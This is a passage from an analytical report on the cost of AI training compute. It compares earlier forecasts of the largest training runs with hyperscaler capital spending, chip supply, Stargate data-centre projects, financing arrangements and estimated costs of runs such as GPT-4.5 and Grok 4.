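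Both ranges extend much further below the median than above it. In the simulation, the fast trend could continue or slow down but not speed up, so the median for 2025 is already close to the fastest growth the method allows. The ranges therefore don't account for the possibility that developers would increase their budgets faster than before.

Epoch AI called the results projections, not predictions, and explicitly did not forecast spending or the price of compute. The projections show where past growth would lead if it continued for a while, but don't account for whether anyone would want to pay for that growth.

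### The superforecasters' $35 million

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants to forecast the compute cost of the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks to humanity. According to Hadshar, only 31 or 32 of the superforecasters answered the relevant questions.

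The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. Each forecaster gave a 5th and a 95th percentile, and the organisers used the median of each as the ends of the range. The range therefore shows how uncertain a typical superforecaster was, and some individuals may have thought sums far above $70 million were quite possible.

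Hadshar inferred from the median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 that spending would double only every 8.4 years, or grow by less than 9% a year. At that rate, the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, the same figure that Cotra's conservative forecast gave for 2025.

The experts expected somewhat more spending than the superforecasters. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the experts' median for 2024 was $60 million, and their forecasts implied growth of 5.7% to 19.5% a year, compared with 6.4% to 11% for the superforecasters. Cotra's two-year doubling time is equivalent to growth of 41% a year. Even if spending started at the superforecasters' upper figure of $70 million and grew at their upper rate of 11%, it would reach about $1 billion only in 2050, 25 years later than on Cotra's curve.

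Between 14 and 21 experts answered each question, including people who worked on biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. Only five or six specialised in AI, which Hadshar considered too few to analyse separately. The tournament is therefore poor evidence of what people in AI expected in 2022.

#### A modest multiple of the current cost

Many of the forecasters estimated the cost of the largest run at the time and then added what Hadshar calls "a modest multiplier". Cotra had instead started from what a company could afford if it had a strong enough reason. The XPT participants who gave higher forecasts tended to reason more like Cotra, starting from company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects and assuming that spending would rise quickly to that level.

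Multiplying the current cost is a reasonable way to forecast two years ahead. Some teams thought the cost of the largest runs had stayed at about $10 million for several years. To grow from that to $35 million at the end of 2024, spending would have to double every 14 or 15 months, which is slower than Cotra's forecast but still fast.

The method works much less well over decades, because a multiplier chosen because it seems modest doesn't account for compound growth. The superforecasters expected spending to rise by a factor of 3.5 in the first two years or so, and then by a factor of less than nine in the following 26. If spending had kept growing at the rate implied by their forecast for 2024, it would have passed $1 billion towards the end of 2030. There are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but a sudden slowdown in 2025 to less than 9% a year, with the largest run costing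 $35 million, would need a separate explanation. Carey and Cotra discussed ceilings hundreds or thousands of times higher than that.

Some of the gap with Cotra's forecast may come from how the forecasters read the question. The question covered unreleased models, and Cotra thought the largest of these cost two to eight times as much as the largest published ones. Hadshar found no mention of this in the forecasters' summaries of their reasoning. If they were thinking only of published models, the same multiplier would raise $35 million to between $70 million and $280 million. The top of that range is close to Cotra's conservative figure but well below $1 billion.

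#### What these figures do to Cotra's dates

Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2090, instead of 2050, when the superforecasters' medians are used as inputs. The date is about 2065 with the inputs from the superforecasters' 90% ranges that most favour early AI, and after 2100 with those that least favour it.

The growth of spending had the largest effect, as a rough calculation shows. By 2050, spending on Cotra's curve reaches the ceiling of 1% of American GDP, about $550 billion. With the superforecasters' figures it reaches about $275 million (the model applies their 2024 figure to 2025), or 2,000 times less. A factor of about 29 comes from the starting values of $1 billion and $35 million, and a factor of about 70 from the growth afterwards. The superforecasters also expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra expected it to halve every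 2.5, which makes a difference of about 15 times over 25 years.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress. Their forecasts implied that the compute needed for a given result would halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra assumed 2 to 3.5 years. They were asked only about image recognition, where progress is probably easier than in AI generally, but their faster rate still made the date somewhat earlier than the other inputs alone would have.

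When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, under a definition based on very fast economic growth. Cotra's model gives about 35% by then with their inputs, so they were not predicting transformative AI in 2090. They probably disagreed with much else in the model, including its estimate of how much compute transformative AI would need. If that requirement is low enough, the model gives an early date even with their spending figures. The exercise shows how much the spending assumption matters if one accepts the rest of Cotra's model.

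### Metaculus on compute and investment

At about the same time, the forecasting website Metaculus ran another tournament with Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global trends. Participants forecast thirty measures for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Metaculus published its report, *Forecasting Our World in Data*, on 1 February 2023. One comment in it refers to the COP27 climate conference of November 2022, so at least some participants were still writing around the time of ChatGPT's release, though they had not yet seen GPT-4.

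The tournament included nearly twenty "Pro Forecasters", chosen from the most accurate 2% of the site's users. At least ten of them answered each question they were given. The tournament was also open to the public, and an average of 19 people answered each question in the public version.

The Pros' median forecast for the highest estimated compute of any large training run was about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP for 2023 and 2.9 × 10^25 for 2025. The public forecast was about twice as high, at 1.3 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25. According to Metaculus, the Pros expected compute to double about every ten months for at least the next few years and saw no sign that growth was about to end. That is slower than the six-month doubling time Epoch AI had measured, but it still means compute would grow 2.3 times a year. If the price of compute halved every two and a half years, spending would have to grow about 1.7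 times a year, far faster than the XPT superforecasters expected after 2024. The Pros thought growth in compute would eventually slow to the rate at which chips improve, perhaps between 2025 and 2040, when budgets would stop rising.

Another question was about total yearly investment in AI companies. This was $176 billion in 2021, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in a question about the same series on another forecasting site, Good Judgment Open (2023). The Pros' median was about $195 billion for 2023 and $340 billion for 2025, and the public forecast was $282 billion and $489 billion. Some Pros expected a weak economy to hold investment back in the near term, while others expected very fast growth. The Pros also worried that the term "AI company" would lose its meaning as more businesses adopted the technology.

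The investment series covers money that investors put into AI companies. It leaves out what Google or Microsoft spends on its own data centres, and it doesn't show how much any company spends on a training run. A correct forecast of investment would therefore be weak evidence that the forecaster had foreseen the rise in training costs or the data-centre boom.

These forecasts were low, but forecasters did not generally underestimate compute. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants in a different Metaculus tournament on AI overestimated growth in compute and underestimated progress on benchmarks.

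### Comparing the forecasts

Some of these forecasts are in dollars and others are in FLOP, so comparing them requires a price for compute. The sources' prices differ by up to a factor of twenty. Lohn and Musser's $450 per petaFLOPS-day is 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. In 2020, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in the middle of the decade, and in 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10^18. The XPT superforecasters expected 7 × 10^17 for the same period. Part of the difference arises because some prices are for later dates and some include bulk discounts, which the XPT question left out.

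In the table, the figures in italics are conversions at the superforecasters' price.

| Forecast | Made in | For | Compute of the largest run (FLOP) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's best guess | 2020 | 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's trend, as extended by Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | end of 2021 | 9 × 10^25 | over $450 million |
| Epoch AI's projection | 2022 | 2025 | 8 × 10^25 | *$110 million* |
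| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | end of 2024 | *2.5 × 10^25* | $35 million |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | end of 2024 | *4 × 10^25* | $60 million |
| Metaculus Pros | late 2022 | 2025 | 2.9 × 10^25 | *$41 million* |
| Metaculus public forecast | late 2022 | 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | *$94 million* |

Measured in compute, the 2022 forecasts for 2024 and 2025 are within a factor of about three of each other, and Cotra's original figure is five times higher than the highest of them. The agreement between the 2022 forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the forecasters extrapolated growth from the same few published models.

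The dollar figures are less certain than the compute figures. The Pros' run of 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP costs $41 million at the superforecasters' price for compute, about $150 million at Lohn and Musser's price, and $8 million at Cotra's revised price. A forecaster could therefore be right about the cost of the largest run but badly wrong about its size, or vice versa.

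## Data-centre spending, chip supply and announced projects, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the largest cloud companies spent about as much on long-lived assets as they had in 2022. This capital expenditure then rose by roughly 60% in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and as of October 2026 the companies planned to increase it by nearly 80% that year.

### Capex from 2019 to 2025

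The table compares three counts, in billions of dollars. The first two come from yearly reviews by the technology blog Platformonomics, starting with *Follow the CAPEX* (2021), and cover cash purchases plus finance leases. The third comes from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the investment company Vanguard.

| Year | Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, with finance leases | The same three and Meta, with finance leases | Vanguard's hyperscalers |
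| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 74 | – | – |
| 2020 | 97 | – | 97 |
| 2021 | 51 without Amazon | – | 131 |
| 2022 | about 127 | – | 159 |
| 2023 | 127 | about 155 | 154 |
| 2024 | about 212 | 251 | 241 |
| 2025 | 344 | 416 | 416 |

(A few of the figures in the first two columns are calculated from the growth rates that Platformonomics gives for each company.)

Vanguard's chart doesn't name its companies. Its totals for 2022 and 2025 are within about 1% of those in Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, which include Oracle and apparently leave out finance leases. Vanguard's chart therefore probably covers the same five companies as Epoch AI but counts only cash. If so, the Vanguard and Platformonomics columns agree in 2020 and 2025 only by coincidence, because Vanguard counts more companies, Platformonomics counts leases,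 and the two differences cancel out in those years.

Epoch AI's series, which begins in 2022, includes Oracle and new finance leases, so its total for 2025 is higher, at nearly half a trillion dollars. By this measure, the five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is about as much as they spent in cash in all of 2022.

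Total capex was flat in 2023, but changes in spending differed widely between companies. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* describes how Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner, increased its capex by 45%, while Meta and Amazon's cloud division AWS cut theirs. Google's capex hardly changed. The company took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its building noticeably, despite already having data centres around the world and long experience of equipping them. By 2025 all four companies in the second column were spending a record share of their revenue on capex, led by Meta at 44% and Microsoft at 39%.

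### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for 2025 range from $359 billion to nearly $500 billion. The lowest is a calculation by Bloomberg for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) quotes. Adding Oracle's cash spending would raise it by $35 billion. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Microsoft, whose capex for "2025" could be any of three figures:

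- **$64.6 billion** is what Microsoft paid in cash during its financial year, which ended in June 2025, according to pq-cybarg's *SEC EDGAR Primary-Source Figures*, a compilation of company filings.
- **$83.1 billion** is what it paid in cash during the calendar year.
- **$118 billion** is the calendar-year figure with $29 billion of finance leases. The other $6 billion or so is probably equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for, which Epoch AI notes is part of the company's own definition.

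If Platformonomics had used the smallest of these figures, its four-company total would be $363 billion instead of $416 billion, only $4 billion above Bloomberg's $359 billion. The choice of financial year and the treatment of leases may therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the two published totals.

Companies can add servers by leasing them instead of buying them outright. Cash capex includes only purchases of property and equipment, so it understates how much equipment a company is adding when some of it is leased. It is still the better measure to compare with the cash coming in, because a finance lease takes little cash when the company signs it.

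### How much of the spending is for AI

Amazon comes closest to reporting the AI share of its capex, because it separates AWS from the rest of the business. AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's $134.7 billion in 2025, or 72%, up from 64% in 2024. The other $38 billion went to things like warehouses, delivery trucks and satellites. According to Platformonomics, the most common mistake in this area is counting all of Amazon's capex as data-centre spending. Even the $96.5 billion isn't all for AI, because AWS also runs a lot of ordinary computing for its customers.

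The IEEE Communications Society post *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* puts AI's share of the five companies' combined capital spending at roughly 75% in 2026.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that without AI the four companies in the table's second column would have kept spending $155 billion a year, as they did in 2023. Everything above that would then be for AI, which makes 63% of the total in 2025 and 79% of the plans for 2026. Some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, which lowers the estimate, but ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's shops would have needed more money as they grew, which raises it. A share of around two thirds in 2025 and three quarters in 2026 seems reasonable, though either figure could easily be ten percentage points off.

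### Plans for 2026

The companies raised their spending plans several times during 2026. The table shows their capex guidance, in billions of dollars, as Platformonomics listed it early in the year and as Quiroz-Gutierrez gave it at the end of October.

| Company | Spent in 2025 | Guidance early in 2026 | Guidance in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 135 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 92 | 180 | up to 205 |
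| Microsoft | 118 | over 140 | about 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 125 | up to 145 |
| Total | 416 | about 645 | up to 740 |

Microsoft doesn't give guidance for calendar years, so its figures are the least certain. They also include finance leases, which makes them higher than analysts' estimates (FactSet, 2026).

Epoch AI extrapolated the spending growth since GPT-4's release, about 72% a year, to $770 billion for 2026. The extrapolation includes Oracle but not SpaceX. Oracle planned to spend about $50 billion in its financial year to May 2026, according to Futurum's *AI Capex 2026*. Adding that to the October guidance gives a total of up to $790 billion, slightly above the extrapolation. Before the companies raised their plans, the guidance from early in the year would have given a total of about $695 billion, and Epoch AI noted at the time that company statements pointed to slower growth than its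 trend.

Some of the increase pays for higher prices rather than more computing. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Meta cited the rising cost of components and data centres when it raised its spending range to $125–145 billion in the spring.

### The supply of chips

Epoch AI converts sales of different AI chips into "H100-equivalents" based on each chip's peak speed. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that most developers wanted in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 300,000 H100-equivalents sold in 2022 and 1.3 million in 2023. The 2022 figure leaves out most of Google's in-house chips.

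AI chips sold worldwide totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents by around the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025 and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024. These figures imply sales of roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 10 million in 2025.

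Nvidia sold most of the AI chips. Its sales of them came to about $29 billion in 2023 and more than $78 billion in 2024, if Epoch AI's assumed prices are right. In the financial year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from all its products, including chips for games and cars, was $215.9 billion, and 56% of that, or $120.1 billion, was profit. A large part of what the hyperscalers spent on chips therefore went to Nvidia's profit rather than to manufacturing, so competition could in principle make computing much cheaper even if the chips didn't improve.

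The chip figures also provide a check on the AI share of capex. Nvidia's and Google's AI chips together cost about $32 billion in 2023 and at least $86 billion in 2024. The five hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they paid for about the same share of new chips, AI chips alone made up an eighth of their capex in 2023 and a fifth in 2024. The full AI share was considerably higher because it also includes servers, networks, buildings and power equipment, but most capex in 2023 probably still went to other things.

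#### What limited supply

Chipmakers could not increase production as fast as customers increased their budgets. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023, and quarterly sales kept rising to 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024.

Making a chip like the H100 takes several steps, and a shortage at any one of them delays the finished product. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which is memory chips stacked so that data reaches the processor quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. In 2023 packaging was in the shortest supply, because TSMC had built only enough capacity for a much smaller market. Memory makers also had to expand, since each new generation of AI chips carries more memory than the last. New production lines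 take a year or more to build and equip, so extra spending in one quarter mostly buys chips in a later year or raises the price of those already on sale.

Google's chips, called TPUs, became an important second source of AI computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them, equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more computing power than Nvidia and Google together added in all of 2023.

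By early 2026 companies were also short of electricity. Microsoft could not fill $80 billion of orders for its cloud service Azure because it lacked the power, according to Futurum. Later that year Epoch AI estimated that the AI output the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough, but such a shortage would help explain why companies kept raising their budgets after years of record spending.

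### Stargate

At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American AI data centres over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, more than any hyperscaler spent in 2024. Eighteen months later, Data Center Knowledge judged that the partners had yet to prove they could turn the plan into working infrastructure, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026).

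The main projects were at very different stages in the second half of 2026:

- **Abilene, Texas.** The first campus began running in 2025, and builders were still expanding it in August 2026. It was then the largest of the data-centre projects under construction in Texas, which were worth $89.5 billion in total, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*.
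- **Stargate Frontier, Shackelford County, Texas.** Vantage Data Centers is building this campus for OpenAI, and construction was well under way in October. In November the state allowed the campus's power supplier to install 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts, as Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*, reports. An earlier permit for 709 megawatts had covered less than half of what the campus needs.
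- **New Mexico.** Oracle owns the chips for this campus and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, about a third of the AI computing power that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. The planned 2.45-gigawatt site could open a year or two late because of trouble getting gas for its fuel cells, according to an analysis by SemiAnalysis that ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) describes.

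Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that in August 2026 OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Ten gigawatts is about four times the planned size of the New Mexico site.

Most of these gigawatts describe what OpenAI's partners may build, or what they have permission to power, and only a small part of them was running by late 2026. The $89.5 billion for Texas gives a sense of the money involved. It covers every company's active data-centre projects in the state that is home to Stargate's two most advanced sites, and it is still less than a fifth of the $500 billion headline. (Construction values may leave out the chips, which often cost more than the building.)

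Stargate's partners never put $500 billion into a single fund, so the amount they have committed is hard to measure. Oracle pays for chips, developers such as Vantage pay for buildings, and OpenAI pays rent for years afterwards. Oracle's chip purchases already count towards its capex, so adding Stargate's $500 billion to the hyperscalers' totals would count some of the money twice.

Politics could also delay the Texas sites. For two months in autumn 2026, the state stopped approving gas plants for data centres. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said during the campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits until new rules were in place.

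### The $3 trillion of commitments

In October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in commitments by the five hyperscalers. This figure is firmer than a headline figure like Stargate's because it comes from contracts that the companies disclosed in their financial reports. Alphabet had the most, with over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Meta had over $800 billion, a little under half of it for data-centre leases that had not yet started.

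The total was about $2.4 trillion in July, but that count left out Oracle, so it can't be compared directly with the October count, which also mixes dates. Microsoft's figures for purchases and construction were from the end of June, while the other companies' were more recent.

The count includes future leases, orders for equipment, buildings and energy, and some spending on the consumer devices that Meta's Reality Labs division makes. It excludes leases that have already begun and the companies' existing debt, as 凤凰网 points out. It also excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's own commitments to rent computing, since neither company is one of the five.

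The $3 trillion of commitments can't be added to capex or compared with a single year of it. An order for chips that arrive in 2027 counts as a commitment now and as capex in 2027. Spread evenly over 20 years, for example, the $1.3 trillion of leases would cost $65 billion a year, less than half of Meta's planned capex for 2026. Payments on operating leases never appear in capex.

Large technology companies also report a "backlog", the money customers have promised to pay for services the companies haven't yet delivered. Google Cloud's backlog was more than $460 billion in the spring of 2026, and Oracle had reported $523 billion of similar obligations a few months earlier. Companies often use these contracts to justify their building plans, but the plans then depend on whether the customers can pay.

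Late in 2024 Microsoft slowed its construction and dropped gigawatts of planned leases before signing them, but it soon sped up again. Platformonomics notes that this happened while Microsoft was renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI.

### Where the money came from

Until 2025 the largest companies could pay for nearly everything from what their businesses earned. edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc*, which compiles the company's filings, shows how quickly Alphabet's position changed. Amounts are in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, and net borrowing is new debt minus repayments.

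| Year | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow | Net borrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 91.7 | 24.6 | 67.0 | −1.2 |
| 2022 | 91.5 | 31.5 | 60.0 | −1.2 |
| 2023 | 101.7 | 32.3 | 69.5 | −0.8 |
| 2024 | 125.3 | 52.5 | 72.8 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 32.1 |

Alphabet nearly tripled its capex between 2022 and 2025 without reducing its free cash flow, because its income grew as well. It still began to borrow heavily in 2025, while spending $46 billion buying back its own shares. Its planned capex for 2026, up to $205 billion, was $40 billion more than its operating cash flow in 2025. Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow both turned negative in the third quarter of 2026.

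Capex overtook operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta earlier than recent trends had suggested. Using data up to early 2026, Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' cash capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 for the group, in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the second half of 2027 for Meta. Amazon's capex had also overtaken its cash flow by mid-2026. Its free cash flow fell to $11.2 billion in 2025 and was minus $7.6 billion over the twelve months to June 2026, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*.

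A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for a server at once but charges the cost against its profits over the server's working life. In 2025 Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capex, charged only $21.1 billion of depreciation, and made a profit of $132 billion. Depreciation will rise in later years as the spending is charged, whether or not the equipment earns enough to cover it.

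#### Borrowing, new shares and leases

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, argued in *Financing the AI boom* that the companies' investment was becoming too large for operating cash flow to cover, and that debt would have to fill the gap. They expected private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market, to play a fast-growing role. Alphabet has since sold 100-year bonds and, according to The Decoder, raised $85 billion by issuing shares.

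Meta's Hyperion data centre is an example of how a company can build without borrowing in its own name:

1. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to own the project.
2. That company raised $30 billion, made up of $27 billion in loans from private credit funds and $3 billion from Blue Owl, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*.
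3. Meta contributed assets and kept a 20% stake. It will pay to use the data centre and count the payments as running costs.
4. If Meta doesn't renew the lease, it must protect the other investors from certain losses.

The loans stay off Meta's balance sheet as long as Meta doesn't control the separate company, although Platformonomics reports that Meta's auditor had reservations about the claim that it doesn't. A BIS article from March 2026, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they have much the same economic effect as debt. They also make capex a less complete measure of the boom, since much of the $30 billion spent on a data centre for Meta's use may never appear in Meta's capex.

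#### Suppliers and customers

Oracle has less cash than the other four and was the first to spend more than its operations brought in. In October 2026 it said it expected positive free cash flow again in 2028. Until then, it planned to have suppliers finance some equipment and customers pay in advance, so that it would need less of its own money at the start of each project.

Hyperscalers also invest in AI developers that agree to spend on the hyperscalers' chips or cloud services. The investors then record some of their own money as revenue. The BIS warned about this practice in its 2026 annual report, according to razomua.media's *Five Companies Spend a Trillion Dollars on AI*. The data centres are real, but this revenue is weaker evidence of demand than money from outside customers.

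Lenders became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). It names Oracle, SoftBank and smaller cloud companies among the borrowers under pressure. In October, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reported that financiers had begun to doubt openly whether the spending could pay off. Two weeks later, the largest hyperscalers confirmed or raised their spending plans for the year.

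## From data-centre spending to the cost of one training run

In 2024, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had capital expenditure of about $250 billion. OpenAI's most expensive training run that year, for GPT-4.5, cost roughly $400 million, about a six-hundredth as much. The table shows the steps from the first figure down to the second, in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
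| Capex of the four companies | 251 | 416 |
| Part of it for AI | about 95 | about 260 |
| OpenAI's compute bill | 6.8 | 16 |
| Part of the bill for research and training | 5 | about 9 |
| Final runs of the models OpenAI released | 0.5 | – |
| The most expensive of those runs | 0.4 | – |

The second row again counts all capex above the 2023 level as AI spending, which is especially crude for 2024. The OpenAI rows come from Epoch AI's estimates, and the $9 billion was a projection.

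OpenAI's bill is one year's rent, mostly on chips that cloud companies bought earlier, and it includes those companies' electricity, staff and profit, so it isn't a share of the same year's AI capex. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that part of capex secures future capacity or maintains existing systems. That part doesn't add computing power in the year it is spent.

Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million of them, Anthropic at least a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned far more than any of these companies, but about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, and its laboratory DeepMind shared the rest with products such as recommendations. DeepMind may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million.

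### What a chip-hour costs

When a developer owns its chips, the amortised cost of a run depends heavily on how long the chips last. Excluding electricity, a run that occupies a $10 billion cluster for three months costs $833 million if the cluster lasts three years, $625 million if it lasts four and $417 million if it lasts six.

A developer that rents its chips pays by the hour, and the calculation starts from their speed. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. In practice it waits for data much of the time. If it reaches 40% of its top speed (its "utilisation"), it does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 70 million chip-hours, and at $2 an hour it costs about $140 million. In general:

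> cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (top speed per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

OpenAI's $16 billion bill suggests that $2 per chip-hour is about right for 2025. The company's computing power grew from around 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during the year. If that growth was steadily exponential, the average was about 900,000, which amounts to 7.9 billion chip-hours over the year, at a cost of $2.03 each.

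Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour then rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for scarce capacity. Developers were also moving to faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200, which performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same 16-bit format. The table shows what 10^26 FLOP would cost under several assumptions, all at 40% utilisation. The $5 hourly price for a B200 is illustrative, not quoted.

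| Hardware | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented H100, 2024–25 | $2.00 | $140 million |
| Rented H100, 2026 | $2.60 | $183 million |
| Rented B200 | $5.00 | $154 million |
| Rented B200, training in 8-bit arithmetic | $5.00 | $77 million |
| Owned data centre, per H100-equivalent | $1.52 | $107 million |

The last row uses Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic trains and runs its models. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts, and Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or $1.43 an hour over four years. Electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour would add about nine cents. (Buildings outlast chips, so writing everything off over four years makes this slightly too high.)

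At the same price of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the $10 billion cluster would hold 200,000 of them. It could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in three months. Electricity for those months would add around $40 million to the $625 million.

Developers who need chips quickly may pay much more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and for part of Colossus 2. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1 alone, each H100-equivalent would cost $5.70 an hour, and 10^26 FLOP would cost $400 million. The actual hourly price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

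Utilisation is at least as uncertain as price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With those ranges, 10^26 FLOP could cost from $120 million to $560 million. Their utilisation figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, so a developer with H100s should usually do better. Even if a developer publishes the exact size of a run, an outsider can easily get its cost wrong by a factor of two.

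### The most expensive runs

The table gives the cost of several well-known training runs. GPT-3's range comes from Lohn and Musser, with their deliberately low price as the lower end. The other costs come from the formula, except for GPT-4.5, where the evidence is about the cluster.

| Model | Released | FLOP | Cost of the final run | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | $1.7–4.6 million | Rental |
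| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | $45–90 million | Rental, A100 chips at $1–2 an hour |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1–5 × 10^25 | $14–70 million | Rental, H100s at $2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | perhaps 2.6 × 10^26 | $390 million ($200–750 million) | Rental, from cluster size and duration |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | $530 million, possibly over $1 billion | Amortised |

OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4's training run, and 2 × 10^25 FLOP is an outside estimate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is a little above the range in the table. He may have been counting more than the final run, and chip utilisation may also have been below the 40% assumed here.

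For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the machines than about the number of operations. The model probably trained at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch AI studied in satellite images. Its estimates, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, were:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s
- 90 to 165 days of training, probably from May to September 2024
- $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour

Multiplying the three low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. But all three quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, the median cost is about $390 million, and there is an 80% chance that the cost is between about $200 million and $750 million. The table's figure of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP is based on the assumption that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

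Grok 4, from xAI, is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, and would take about 350 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Amortised cost is the natural measure because xAI owned its main cluster. At New Carlisle's amortised cost of $1.52 an hour, the run would cost about $530 million. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost $700 million.

Both figures for Grok 4 may be too low, because they assume all of its training was equally efficient. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning uses less of the chips' capacity than ordinary training does. If half of Grok 4's operations were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the same total number of operations would take nearly 900 million chip-hours and cost about $1.3 billion. At 20% utilisation, the run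 would cost $800 million.

Some runs in 2026 may well have been larger. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to train its next flagship model after GPT-5 with more compute than it had used for GPT-4.5, and by the end of the year OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-6. But the companies keep the sizes of their runs secret for competitive reasons, and the best evidence on 2026 models, a disclosure by Anthropic, points to smaller runs than outsiders had assumed.

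### What developers spend on compute in a year

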